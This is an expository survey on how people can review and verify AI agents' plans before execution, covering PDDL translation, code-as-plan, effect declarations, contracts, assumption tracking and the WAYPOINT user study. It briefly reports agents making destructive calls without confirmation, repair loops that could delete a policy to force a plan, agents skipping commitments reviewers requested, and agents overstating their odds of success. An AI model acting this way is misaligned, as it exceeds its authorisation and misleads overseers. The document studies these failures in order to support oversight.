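Few administrators can write PDDL, but language models can translate an ordinary request into it. Translation was originally used partly to make up for the models' poor planning, since a traditional planner could solve the translated problem. Newer models need less help, and for strong models the main reason to translate is now that software can check the result. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 newly created tasks, compared with 234 for the best traditional planner, with a validator checking the solutions. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), translation into PDDL substantially improved GPT-5.4's results on a standard set of planning tests but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which solved about 97% either way.

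A validator can also test agents that never write PDDL. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave agents tasks in ordinary language and judged their actions against a hidden PDDL model. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks offline but only 40% online, where agents mostly acted without inspecting the current state.

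A translation can follow the syntax of PDDL, have a solution, and still describe the wrong task. Zuo and colleagues built *Planetarium* to measure how often this happens. It contains 145,918 task descriptions, each paired with a correct problem file, from three simple domains, such as stacking blocks. Their program compares a model's file with the correct one by turning both into graphs of objects and facts, filling in any facts that the goal implies, and testing whether the graphs match. In 2024, 96.1% of GPT-4o's files followed the syntax and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. Some of the errors were technical rather than misreadings of the request, as when models added object types that the supplied domain didn't use, which happened often.

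Models have since improved a lot on these domains. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models the domain file and asked them to write the problem file. The system checked that each file followed the syntax, fitted the domain and led to a plan that VAL confirmed. A second language model, the critic, judged whether the file was faithful to the description. If a file failed any of these checks, the first model received feedback and could try again, up to three attempts in all. The researchers then compared the final files with reference versions. The figures below are for models that received no worked example.

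| Tasks and measure | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planetarium*: passed all the automatic checks | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| *Planetarium*: same meaning as the reference | 26.7% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Times and quantities: passed all the automatic checks | 50.0% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| Times and quantities: same structure as the reference | 0.0% | 6.7% | 25.0% |

The last row uses a stricter comparison, in which a file must match the reference in everything except object names. A file can fail this comparison and still describe the task correctly, so the low figures don't show that most files were wrong. But models sometimes made errors that matter, such as leaving out what the plan was supposed to minimise or giving incomplete starting quantities. VAL can't detect these errors because it checks the plan only against the file the model wrote.

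The critic is meant to catch such mistakes, but it wasn't reliable. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 files by hand and found that it had judged 13 correctly. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. This is a small sample, and the main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, an older and fairly weak model, as both translator and critic.

Repair can also make a translation less faithful. On a group of tasks that included logistics and satellite scheduling, feedback raised GPT-4.1 mini's acceptance rate from 40.0% to 41.7% but lowered its exact-match rate from 66.7% to 56.7%. *PDDLCoder* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to fix an unsolvable domain or problem file. This makes sense if the file contains a mistake, but some problems should have no solution. If company policy forbids deleting any of the selected accounts, the correct result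 is that no plan exists, and a model that keeps editing the files until it finds a plan may remove the policy from them.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested whether models recognise a request that the domain can't express. Employees of a company that tests video games wrote 90 goals in ordinary language, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL. The supplied domains could express only 45 of the goals. Six models from 2025 handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly, and only one answer contained a syntax error. The most common mistake was to write a formal goal for a request that the domain couldn't express, which each model did two to four times. Models made this mistake much more often before the prompt included examples of goals that they should refuse.

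The same mistake could produce the faulty deletion plan. If a domain includes login dates but not interface traffic, it can't express "unused". A good translator would point this out, but a poor one would substitute `inactive` and return a file that passes every formal check. Balyo and colleagues also simplified the problem by taking the initial state directly from the game, which works well when the software records every relevant fact. For the deletion plan, the program that extracts the facts would still have to query the right table.

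All of these accuracy figures depend on having a correct reference specification to compare the translation with. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that new domains don't have one. An administrator who asks for a deletion has no correct PDDL file to check against, so somebody has to judge whether the translation matches the request.

### Semi-formal plans

Some systems formalise only part of a plan, so that people can still read it. NormCode (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) formalises how information passes between steps. Each step must declare its inputs and can access nothing else. Some steps contain an ordinary phrase such as "summarize the text", which a language model carries out. Others only select, combine or repeat data and run without a model, so a reviewer can tell which parts of the plan involve a model's judgement. The compiler also produces a plain-English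 version that people who don't know the notation can read before the plan runs.

In the deletion, the step "decide which accounts are unused" would have to list its inputs. If it listed only the login column, a reviewer who knew about the programming interface could see that the traffic records were missing. NormCode doesn't define preconditions and effects as PDDL does, so a reviewer can see what information a step used but can't prove that the step used it correctly. Guan and colleagues demonstrated NormCode by using it to add numbers in different bases, with 100% accuracy, and to run its own compiler. Neither demonstration tested whether it helps reviewers find more mistakes.

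VeriPlan (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), a system built for everyday tasks such as scheduling a week, formalises the user's rules instead. A language model, GPT-4, writes a plan, extracts rules from the user's request and translates them into linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always", "eventually" and "not until". For example, an administrator might require that the agent not delete an account until it has checked the account's traffic. VeriPlan then translates the rules back into English, and the user confirms or corrects them. A model checker, a program that examines every state the plan can reach, reports any broken rules, and the language model tries again. It makes up to three attempts before asking the user to adjust the rules.

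Users can also set how strictly each rule applies. If a rule is set below full strictness, the model checker may skip it in a given check, and a plan that breaks it can still count as valid, with a notice to the user. Lower strictness suits a preference, such as holding meetings in the morning, better than a rule about deleting customers' accounts.

Confirming the English version of a rule doesn't guarantee that the formula is right. In one example that Lee and colleagues give the translator, a robot should keep cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out. The published formula requires it to clean until it finishes or its battery is *not* dead, so a robot with a charged battery could stop immediately. A user who saw only the English sentence would have no reason to object. The language model also translates the plan for the model checker, and the user doesn't confirm that translation.

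Lee and colleagues tested VeriPlan with 12 people, each of whom used four versions in two of three scenarios. The versions were the full system, one without the strictness sliders, one without the rule translator, and a language model alone. Participants rated the full system as more useful than the other versions. They also rated its plans more highly, and were more satisfied with it, than with the language model alone or the version without the rule translator. Ratings for ease of use didn't differ significantly. These ratings are opinions, and the study didn't report how often the plans were correct.

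The interviews suggest that people valued being able to correct the rules. Without the rule translator, five of the 12 participants gave up after at most two attempts, because the system had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't correct the mistakes. One participant said that if the rules were wrong, every plan would need checking by hand anyway. Three participants wanted the system to remember confirmed rules, because they had to re-enter their instructions in each new interaction.

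## Programs and scripts as plans

A program can serve as a plan if someone reads it before a computer runs it. The reviewer then approves the same text that the computer executes. With a prose plan, the reviewer depends on how the executor interprets the words, and a step in a PDDL plan, such as `delete a1`, needs other software to turn it into the database command that a script would already contain.

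### From GOLOG to agents that write code

The idea is older than language models. Levesque, Reiter and colleagues (1997), in *Golog*, introduced a language for controlling robots and software agents. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, in *IndiGolog*, a later version, describe the approach as a middle ground between planning and ordinary programming. The programmer writes a sketch that leaves some choices open, and an interpreter uses the preconditions and effects of each action to find a way of running the sketch to the end. One step of the account deletion could look like this:

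```
π a. [inactive(a)?; back-up(a); (delete(a) | deactivate(a))]
```

Here `π a` means "pick some account", the question mark tests a condition, and the vertical bar offers a choice. If the domain model forbids deleting accounts with unpaid invoices, the interpreter has to deactivate those accounts instead. When a sketch has few open choices, the interpreter has little to search and a reviewer can see nearly everything the program will do. As the programmer leaves more choices open, the interpreter's job becomes more like planning, and the reviewer is approving a range of possible executions.

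Language models made it practical to write a new program for each request. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a model to write Python for robots. Asked to move a Coke can "a bit to the right", earlier systems produced steps such as "Move a bit right" and relied on the robot having a skill for that. The new system wrote code that added 0.1 (10 cm) to the gripper's position. A reviewer can object to 10 cm much more easily than to "a bit". But the model could also call functions that didn't exist yet, which it was then prompted to write. A reviewer who read only the top-level program might see little more than the names of those functions.

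*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared Python with two fixed formats that allow one tool call at a time. On 82 tasks that needed several tools, the best model of the time, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% with Python and 53.7% with the better of the other two. It also needed fewer turns with Python, because one program can repeat a step for every item in a list.

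Agents now routinely write scripts that call their tools. One likely reason, according to Cloudflare's *Code Mode*, is that models are trained on far more real code than examples of tool calls. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a script that checks the expenses of 20 employees and returns only those who overspent. The ordinary loop would query the model 20 times. In a test with 75 project-management tools, scripts cut the text the model had to read by about 38% without affecting accuracy.

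The saving comes from keeping intermediate results away from the model, which also reduces safety. In the ordinary loop, an agent might notice something odd about the fortieth account and stop. When a script does the deleting, the model sees only what the script prints, so the script's writer or reviewer has to anticipate the odd cases. The developer's software can still intervene, because the script pauses at each tool call and waits for that software to supply the result.

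### The account deletion as a script

An agent could write the deletion as follows, with the question mark standing for the cutoff date.

```python
cutoff = two_years_ago()
accounts = db.query("SELECT id FROM accounts WHERE last_login < ?", cutoff)

for account in accounts:
    backup.save(account.id)
    db.delete(account.id)

print(len(accounts), "accounts deleted")
```

The second line defines "unused" as having an old login date, so a reviewer who knows the programming interface can see the mistake. The loop backs up each account before deleting it. It doesn't pause between batches or limit how many accounts it deletes, so if the query returned all 50,000 accounts, the script would delete them all. The one-sentence plan didn't specify any of these points.

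The script leaves other things out. `db.delete` is as ambiguous as "delete" was in the prose plan, and it doesn't show whether the database also removes the customer's invoices. The script also doesn't show whether `backup.save` might return before it has finished saving. The numbers 4,120 and 310 are missing because they depend on the data, although someone could find the total by running the script on a copy of the database.

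A script can also ask a language model to make a decision:

```python
    if ask_model("Is this account unused?", account) == "yes":
        backup.save(account.id)
        db.delete(account.id)
```

A reviewer can see both possible outcomes for each account but can't tell which one the model's answer will select. The reviewer can still establish some facts that hold whatever the model answers, such as that the script requests a backup before every deletion. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) recommends this arrangement, in which the program controls the order of work and the limits on it, and the model's answers select the branches.

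In other systems, even the code on a branch doesn't exist at the time of review. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes programs with gaps that a model fills with new code when execution reaches them. The new code may contain further gaps. For each gap in the program, a person who reads it beforehand sees a description of the task and the type of result it must return, such as a whole number or a list of names.

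The same problem arises in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts, written by Claude, that can start up to 1,000 agents in a run. Anthropic says "A workflow moves the plan into code", but the script itself can't open files or run commands. It passes instructions in ordinary language to agents that can. A line such as `agent("Delete the accounts unused for two years")` is executable, but the instruction in it is as ambiguous as it would be outside the script.

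### Rice's theorem

No software can correctly determine, for every possible script, whether it is safe. This follows from a result that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In its usual modern form, Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program does when it runs, not on how someone wrote it, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

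No checker can always determine correctly whether a script would ever delete an active customer's account. Suppose one could. Take any program P that has no access to the database, and write a script that runs P and then deletes an active account. The script will delete the account if P finishes but not if P runs forever, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

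So no checker can always give a correct answer while handling every program. But a checker can still be useful if it accepts only programs in a restricted language, sometimes returns "unsure", or rejects some harmless scripts. The deletion script is much simpler than the theorem's worst case, since it loops once over a finite list.

The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. Before running a robot program, Liang and colleagues checked that it contained no import statements, no names beginning with two underscores, and no calls to `exec` or `eval`. The last two run text as code, so a program could use them to build and run a command that a search of its text would miss.

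### Restricted languages and type checks

*SPA* (2026) uses a small planning language in which a plan can read, extract, branch, repeat, act and report. Conditions can't contain arbitrary computation, and a plan can't calculate the arguments it passes to a tool. These limits let a checker decide, without running the plan, whether the plan breaks the rules on where confidential or untrusted data may go. The small set of step types also makes it easier for a model to write valid plans.

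*SEVerA* (2026) has a model write agent programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its stated conditions. The programs can't import other code or call themselves, and every path through them must end with a required condition satisfied. For the deletion, that condition might be that the program deletes only accounts returned by the query. The verifier could not prove that no deleted customer still uses the service, because the program contains no information about who uses it.

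*LACUNA* lets a model write ordinary code in the language Scala, but the compiler checks each new piece before any of it runs. In one example, a model must subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a whole number. Its code subtracts the 50 but then returns text. The compiler rejects the whole piece, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. In a test on web research, the compiler rejected 8.6% of what the model wrote. Only rejected code is guaranteed to have no effect, so a deletion script that the compiler accepted could still stop halfway if the database failed.

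The compiler can also limit what new code can access. If the surrounding program provides only a read-only connection to the database, code that deletes an account won't compile.

According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, checking a workflow without running it works only if the workflow is finite and fixed in advance, but most agents in realistic use decide their next steps as they go. *LACUNA* partly avoids this limitation by checking each piece of code as the model produces it. That check happens so late that a person is unlikely to be watching, so the compiler reviews the code instead.

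### Tools with declared effects

A checker can follow a script more closely if each tool comes with a statement of what it reads and changes. Compilers have long used such statements to decide which operations they can safely reorder. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) applies them to agents, distinguishing four kinds of effect.

| Declared effect | Meaning | Example in the deletion |
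|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result without touching any data | Working out the cutoff date |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Querying the accounts |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Deactivating an account |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Erasing an account |

Each tool's declaration also lists the resources it reads and writes, and whether it is idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same result as running it once. Cancelling an order is idempotent, but sending an email isn't. The declarations support three rules: an agent may make a destructive call only after the user has confirmed a proposal, it must not repeat a write that isn't idempotent, and it must read the current data before changing that data. In 498 office tasks, an untrained small model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 destructive calls without confirmation.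 Kovalenko and Redchych counted these by replaying the model's recorded actions, so they needed no human judge.

*ETAS* (2026) moves such checks to before a program runs. The code declares the effects of each tool and agent, and the compiler compares them with a contract. A contract might let a reviewing agent query a model and read files but not change them, or require approval before any write.

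These checks depend on accurate declarations. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only or destructive, but its specification treats these marks as hints. If the declaration for `db.delete` leaves out an effect, such as removing invoices, the checker will miss it, just as a validator misses an effect left out of a PDDL action. Even with perfect declarations, the checker would miss that the deletion script reads the wrong column, because the script still reads each account before deleting it and follows all three rules once the administrator has confirmed it.

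### Checking commands and edits before they run

Much of an agent's work consists of single commands and file edits, which simpler software can check. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a checker on 9,930 commands for 482 command-line tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid, and the rest had one of four faults: a nonexistent tool, broken syntax, an unsupported long option, or an unsupported short option. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in a few milliseconds.

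The checks for syntax and missing tools caught half of all errors with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from the check on options, which relied on each tool's help text and missed some real options. When the checker ignored one ambiguous kind of option, false alarms fell to 7.0% and it caught as many errors as before.

Four fifths of the test commands were invalid, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. The only real model output in the study included 42 commands, all valid. If 100 of every 10,000 commands were invalid, the checker would catch about 96 of them and reject 990 valid ones, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. Althoubi recommends blocking commands only for bad syntax or a missing tool, and giving a warning for a doubtful option. That seems right, since people who see ten false alarms for each real one will probably stop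 reading them.

The study also tested 640 edits to Python files. An edit can specify where it applies by quoting the existing text or by giving a position, such as "replace lines 40 to 52". Files often change after an agent reads them but before its edit arrives. To simulate this, Althoubi shifted lines or changed the indentation before applying the edits.

| How the edit finds its place | Applied correctly after the change | Silently changed the wrong place |
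|---|---|---|
| Quoted text, exact match | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0.0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff (quotes the surrounding lines) | 37.5–53.6% | 0.0% |
| Line numbers | 0.0% | 99.1% |

An edit that quotes the old text usually fails visibly if that text has moved or changed, and the agent can read the file again and retry. An edit by line number includes no old text to check against the file, so it overwrites whatever is now on those lines and reports success. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of edits that named a function hit a different function with the same name. With approximate matching, the rate of silent errors rose to 39.3% for edits with more than one part.

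Database commands can use the same protection. Suppose the reviewer approves a list of accounts on Monday, the owner of account 7031 logs in on Wednesday, and the script runs on Thursday. A plain command to delete account 7031 would still delete it, but a command to delete it *if its last login is still before the cutoff* would leave it alone.

That wouldn't save the 310 customers, whose login dates really are old. A check of this kind shows that the computer can carry out a command as written, in the place the writer meant. It doesn't test whether the command serves its purpose. The deletion script would pass, because it is valid, correctly typed and aimed at exactly the rows it describes. To catch the error, somebody has to add the check for recent traffic to the script, and the reviewer then approves that check along with the rest.

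### Who can read the script

The precision of code helps only people who understand what the code does, which takes more than recognising the words. The query above has another flaw. An account that nobody has ever logged in to has no login date, and SQL, the query's language, leaves out rows where that date is missing. The script would therefore keep some of the accounts that the administrator most wanted to remove. An experienced database engineer might notice this, but most administrators probably wouldn't.

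Software companies deal with this partly by showing people something simpler. Before running a workflow in a terminal, Claude Code lists the workflow's planned phases and offers the script under "View raw script". In auto mode, it asks for approval only before the first workflow and reuses the answer after that. Claude writes both the phase titles and the script, so a user who approves a phase called "Remove unused accounts" is again reviewing a prose plan, with the added risk that the title doesn't match the code.

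A company could have an engineer read the script and ask the administrator only about the choices that require knowledge of the business, such as which column shows that an account is unused. This works only if the engineer recognises that the column was a choice. The person most likely to know that 310 customers never log in may work in customer support and have no reason to read the script.

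## Stating assumptions, expected effects and resource limits

The colleague in customer support who knows about the 310 customers could correct the deletion plan without reading any code if each step gave its reasons. An annotated step lists the assumption behind the action, the evidence for it, the expected effect, a budget and a condition for stopping. The expected effect has a tolerance, meaning how far the result may differ before it counts as a failure. The deletion step could look like this:

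| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Back up and erase the 4,120 selected accounts, in random order |
| Assumption | Nobody uses these accounts |
| Evidence | Every last login is more than two years old. The agent checked no other source. |
| Expected effect | Between 45,880 and 45,930 accounts remain, which allows for 50 new customers. The service refuses no requests from owners of erased accounts. |
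| Budget | 8,240 to 8,700 database calls, with a cap of 9,000. Two days. Permission to erase accounts but not backups. |
| Stopping condition | Pause for a day after the first 50 accounts. Stop if the service has refused any request from their owners. |

The administrator would agree with the assumption, because it only repeats the request. The evidence field reveals the mistake, because it shows that the agent judged use by logins, and the support colleague knows customers who never log in.

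### Preconditions and contracts

Computer scientists have attached conditions to the steps of programs since the 1960s. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that people now usually write as {P} S {Q}. It means that if P is true before program S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For the two actions in the deletion:

```
{stored a1, inactive a1}  back-up a1  {stored a1, inactive a1, backed-up a1}
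{stored a1, inactive a1, backed-up a1}  delete a1  {deleted a1}
```

Hoare's rule of composition joins two steps if the first produces exactly what the second requires:

```
{stored a1, inactive a1}  back-up a1; delete a1  {deleted a1}
```

The condition `backed-up a1` is no longer in the precondition because the first step makes it true. No step makes `inactive a1` true, so it remains as an assumption. Hoare recommended listing premises that a programmer can't prove as preconditions. For example, if a program relies on a peculiarity of one machine, the programmer would list it so that anyone who moves the program knows what to check. A triple doesn't guarantee that the program finishes, which is one reason to add a time limit.

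Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, treated such conditions as a contract between software and whatever calls it. In Meyer's example, a client gives a Paris courier a parcel of no more than 5 kg and pays 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours and can't add conditions later. The caller is at fault if a precondition is false, and the called software is at fault if the promised result doesn't follow. So when a deletion tool that requires inactive accounts erases the 310, the tool has worked correctly and the agent that passed them to it is at fault.

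Meyer also advised against checking the same condition in both the caller and the routine it calls, because redundant checks make software more complicated and so less reliable. That makes sense when programmers can test the caller thoroughly. An agent that may have misread the database is a less dependable caller, so a second check inside the deletion tool is probably worth the extra code.

### Causal links and triangle tables

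A causal link records that one step makes true a fact that a later step needs. One such link runs from `back-up a1` to `delete a1` through the fact `backed-up a1`. It shows why the backup is in the plan. It also shows that no step between the two may make that fact false, as clearing old backups would. McAllester and Rosenblatt, in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, described a planner that builds plans from these links. Levine (2012), in *Monitoring the Execution of Temporal Plans for Robotic Systems*, extracted them from finished plans so that a monitor could detect a disturbance that threatened a later action.

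The STRIPS researchers had an earlier way to record the same information. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored each plan in a "triangle table", which shows what every step needs and where it comes from. This is a simplified one for the deletion:

| Needed by | From the initial state | From `back-up a1` | From `delete a1` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `back-up a1` | `stored a1` | | |
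| `delete a1` | `stored a1`, `inactive a1` | `backed-up a1` | |
| The goal | | | `deleted a1` |

The "initial state" column lists the facts the plan relies on but doesn't bring about. Software can fill it in from the domain model, so the planner doesn't have to list its own assumptions. But the column can contain only facts that are in the domain model.

The table also guides execution. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described a program called PLANEX that looks for the latest point in the plan from which the rest can still succeed. For the deletion, it would repeat these checks after every action:

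1. If `deleted a1` is true, the task is finished.
2. Otherwise, if `stored a1`, `inactive a1` and `backed-up a1` are all true, run `delete a1`.
3. Otherwise, if `stored a1` and `inactive a1` are true, run `back-up a1`.
4. Otherwise, ask the planner for a new plan.

PLANEX would therefore skip the backup if one already existed, repeat it if it failed, and leave the account alone if its owner came back. Fikes traced how it should handle a robot that had an inaccurate map and had to push three boxes together. The robot finds that two of the boxes are already touching and skips that push. Later it finds a door closed and plans a route through two others.

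The robot corrects its map by bumping into things and taking pictures. A deletion agent needs a similar way to correct its assumptions, because if the monitor recalculates `inactive` from the login date each time, it will find all 310 customers inactive.

### Load-bearing assumptions

For 4,120 accounts, the first column of the table would contain 8,240 facts, and a reviewer needs to know which ones deserve attention. The RAND Corporation developed a method for this while helping the US Army with long-range planning. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if the plan would have to change significantly if it were false, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the period the plan covers. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name calls important assumptions "load-bearing".

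Planners can respond to a load-bearing, vulnerable assumption in three ways. They can choose a signpost, which is an event or threshold that shows the assumption is failing. They can take a shaping action to keep the assumption true, or a hedging action to prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example of driving to a restaurant in an unreliable car, repairing the car is a shaping action and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

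In the deletion plan, the assumption `stored a1` matters little, because if the account is already gone, there is nothing to delete. The assumption that login dates reflect use is load-bearing, and it is vulnerable because the company may add new ways to connect that don't update the login date. Traffic from an account with an old login date would be a signpost that the assumption is failing. The company could shape the assumption by making the programming interface update the login date, or hedge against its failure by deactivating accounts for a month before erasing them.

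RAND's method deals with assumptions about the future, such as whether an army's weapons will still be effective in 15 years, but the agent's assumption was already false when it wrote the plan. Signposts are useful for plans that run for months, but someone reviewing a deletion that takes one day needs evidence that its assumptions are true now.

### Estimates, ranges and caps

Later versions of PDDL can express a budget as a number that actions reduce. Both actions in the deletion could include these conditions along with their existing ones:

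```
:precondition (>= (calls-left) 1)
:effect (decrease (calls-left) 1)
```

If the problem file sets `calls-left` to 8,000, a validator will reject the plan of 8,240 actions before any of them runs. In the model, every action uses exactly one call, but real calls sometimes fail and the executor has to repeat them.

Unlike an estimate, a hard cap is a limit at which software stops the executor, so it works even if the estimate is badly wrong. But it can interrupt the work partway through, with half the accounts erased. A plan with a cap should therefore describe the state the database will be in if the executor reaches the cap.

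A range is more useful than a single figure. If the plan predicts 8,240 calls and the executor makes 8,600, the reviewer can't tell whether that is normal. A predicted range of 8,240 to 8,700 shows that it is, and gives a reason for setting the cap at 9,000. A range also reflects how much agents vary. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that when the same agent repeated a long, specialised task, it often finished on some runs but not others.

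*BAGEN* (2026) asks agents partway through a task how many more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) they will need. The agent must give a low and a high figure, or answer "impossible" if it can't finish within the limit. The instructions ask for the narrowest range that still covers the true figure, because a wide enough range would always be right but useless. *TokenCast* (2026) also updates its forecasts during a run, based on the record of calls so far. An estimate made after the first 50 deletions could account for how often calls had actually failed.

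### How well agents predict their own performance

Agents' forecasts about themselves are mostly poor, and the errors don't all go in the same direction. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) asked coding agents to predict their token use before starting, and they consistently predicted too little. But in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), models overestimated how long they would take by a factor of four to seven. They often predicted minutes, as a person might need, for tasks that took seconds. On pairs of tasks designed so that the harder-looking one was not necessarily slower, models did no better than chance at picking the slower one. Agents still mismanage their time even when they receive timestamps, according to *AgentTime* (2026).

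Agents are also too confident of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances on command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their estimates by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

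Changing how agents are asked for estimates helps somewhat. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by telling agents to look for bugs. Estimates made before a task also tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference wasn't always significant. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, giving agents more information about the task improved their calibration, but more reasoning had almost no effect.

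*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained small models by rewarding confidence that matched their results. The models got better at predicting which tasks they would fail, but not at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. Such predictions could help a company decide whether to assign database deletions to an agent at all, but they wouldn't reveal a flaw in a particular deletion plan. For cost and success rates, a reviewer would do better to rely on records of similar past runs than on the planner's own figures.

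### WAYPOINT

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, built and tested a system that adds many of these annotations to coding agents' plans. They first interviewed 10 software practitioners, most of them at large companies. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or skipped the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they expected to check the code later or could undo it. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Another said that repeated confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

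In response, WAYPOINT makes the agent label the support for each consequential assumption. There are four kinds, shown here with examples from the deletion:

| Support | What the plan gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the project's files | The file and the relevant part of it | The code that updates the login date |
| A claim from outside | The named source | A manual stating that every connection updates the date |
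| A planned check | A link to the check | A traffic query before the first deletion |
| None | The assertion alone | "Customers always log in" |

If an assumption has no evidence in the files, the plan must either link it to a check or explain what happens if it is false. In the last example, the agent would have to write that customers who don't log in could lose their service, which should make an administrator pause. A label can still be misleading. The agent could cite real code that updates the login date, but that code is evidence about logins, not about whether customers use their accounts.

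Each phase of the plan ends with a "gate", a list of conditions that are either met or not. Where the agent can test a condition, the plan names the command and the expected result. A person judges matters such as visual layout, and the agent may not mark those conditions as met. Reviewers can comment on any passage, edit the text, change the conditions or reject an assumption. WAYPOINT treats an assumption as accepted unless someone rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this to avoid another series of routine confirmations, but it means that reviewers also accept assumptions they didn't read.

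Sixteen developers then each planned two new features for an open-source bookmark manager, one with WAYPOINT and one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. One feature let users recover deleted bookmarks. After the developers accepted their plans, agents carried out all 32 without further help.

| Measure | WAYPOINT | Plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise a plan | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
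| Requests for tests or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| Requests about the plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed (out of 5) | 3.88 | 3.38 |
| Reviewers' commitments that the agent followed | 31 of 33 | 11 of 18 |
| Average time to carry out a plan | 21.7 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
| Average cost to carry out a plan | $4.15 | $3.29 |

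Developers started 21 rounds of revision with each system, so the extra review time, which includes the agent's revisions, didn't come from more rounds. They used WAYPOINT to ask for more substantial changes and spent less effort on making the plan readable.

Developers were more willing to let the agent proceed with a WAYPOINT plan, but their scores on a short comprehension quiz didn't differ significantly. Fifteen of the 16 still said WAYPOINT gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. The researchers didn't plant false assumptions in the plans, so the study can't show whether the developers' greater confidence was justified. The tests of the finished features can't show this either, because all 32 versions passed, as did 16 that agents wrote without a plan.

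The commitments in the table are changes that reviewers requested and that the accepted plans included. Agents didn't follow seven of them in plan mode. Six of these concerned testing, final checks or working in small stages. In the seventh, a developer had asked for a shared component to avoid changing 83 places in the code separately. The agent created the component, used it in one place and changed the others individually.

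The two groups of commitments are hard to compare because they differ in size and content and come from only 13 developers. WAYPOINT also instructs the executor to record evidence for each condition it can test, so the better result may come more from those instructions than from the review. Most of the developers had five years' experience or less, and none knew the code beforehand.

### Assumptions the planner doesn't recognise

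A planner can list only the assumptions it recognises, so it may leave out the dangerous ones. In RAND's work for the Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind a plan for future warfare, eight of them unstated. Of the examples they published, they considered only the unstated ones arguably important. They also accepted that planners can never know when they have found every assumption.

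One of WAYPOINT's two partial answers is an "extraction pass", in which the agent rereads its draft plan for premises it used but didn't state. This could well reveal that the deletion plan equates "unused" with an old login date. But because the same model rereads the plan, it can find a premise it forgot to write down more easily than a fact it never knew. Felder and colleagues didn't test the pass separately.

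The plan must also state a research boundary, listing which code, documents and systems the agent inspected and which it couldn't reach. An agent that has no information about the traffic records won't list them as unreachable. The support colleague could still notice that they are missing from the list of inspected sources, which software could compile from the log of tool calls. In the interviews, one practitioner recalled a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". In such cases the boundary helps only if the plan reaches someone who knows about the constraint. Dewar recommends showing outsiders the list of assumptions with a note that these are all the planners could think of, which encourages the outsiders to add what seems obvious.

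Checking the expected effects can reveal a false assumption that nobody listed. If the executor erases 50 of the 4,120 accounts at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the 310 active customers is about 98%. Active customers connect every day, so the service would refuse a request from an erased account before the pause ended, and the executor would stop. About four customers would lose up to a day's service before the administrator restored their accounts from the backups. The same check would not reveal a legal duty to keep the records, because breaching that duty would not make any customer's request fail.

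## Previews and diffs of the changes a plan would make

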